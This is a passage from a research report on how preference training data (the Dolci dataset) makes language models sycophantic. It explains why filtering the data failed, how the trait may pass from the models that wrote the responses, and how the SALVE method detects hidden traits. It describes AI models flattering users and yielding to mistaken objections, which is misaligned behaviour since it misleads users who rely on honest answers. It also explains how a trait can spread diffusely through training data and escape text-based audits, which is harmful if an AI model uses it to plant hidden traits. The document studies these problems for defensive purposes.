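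*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that preferred responses in Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, though the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

### Why filtering failed

Blank and colleagues also looked for a subset of Dolci responsible for the sycophancy. They computed how DPO had changed the model's internal activity on the test questions, then ranked the training pairs by how closely the difference between chosen and rejected responses matched the direction of that change. Removing the top 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy, although removing the top 30,000 by the same method had eliminated 63% of another unwanted behaviour in earlier work.

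A second method picked the 25,000 pairs whose chosen responses gained the most likelihood, relative to the rejected ones, when a model was instructed to be sycophantic. Training on these pairs raised sycophancy by less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs. Yet training on 75,000 random pairs raised it as much as training on the full dataset, so a developer could delete over 70% of Dolci at random without reducing sycophancy. The signal seems to be spread thinly over nearly all the pairs.

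It is less certain that sycophancy itself passes from writer to student. Larger models in these families tend to be more capable and more sycophantic, so $\ln(s_C/s_R)$ also tracks the difference in ability. Training a model to resemble a strong writer and not a weak one might teach it to take users' messages more seriously in general, including mistaken objections. Comparing two writers of equal ability, one fine-tuned to be more sycophantic, would separate these explanations. The experiments covered only students of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one kind of sycophancy.

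### What reading the text can miss

Under either explanation, methods that only read the text would probably have missed the problem. Counting agreement gives the wrong sign, there is no sycophantic subgroup for clustering to find, and a language model reading the pairs would mostly find that the preferred answers are better. Averaging a model's internal features over the dataset might detect a difference too small to notice in any one pair, but someone would still have to connect it to giving in under pressure.

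The most useful clue was which model wrote each response. A developer who has that record can test those models for sycophancy before training, though this only works for traits that someone thinks to test. The developer can also mix responses from many models on both sides. Training on the other large part of Dolci, where GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, produced less than half the increase.

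*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that uses the training loss to identify the trait a model would learn from a dataset. SALVE searches for a written instruction that makes a model's preferences match the dataset's labels as closely as possible, as measured by the DPO loss. The resulting instruction describes the trait. SALVE detected sycophancy and misalignment in sets of 25,000 pairs that looked unrelated to either. Researchers had selected those pairs from a pool of 740,000 because they carried the trait strongly, which made it easier to detect than a signal as diffuse as the one in Dolci.
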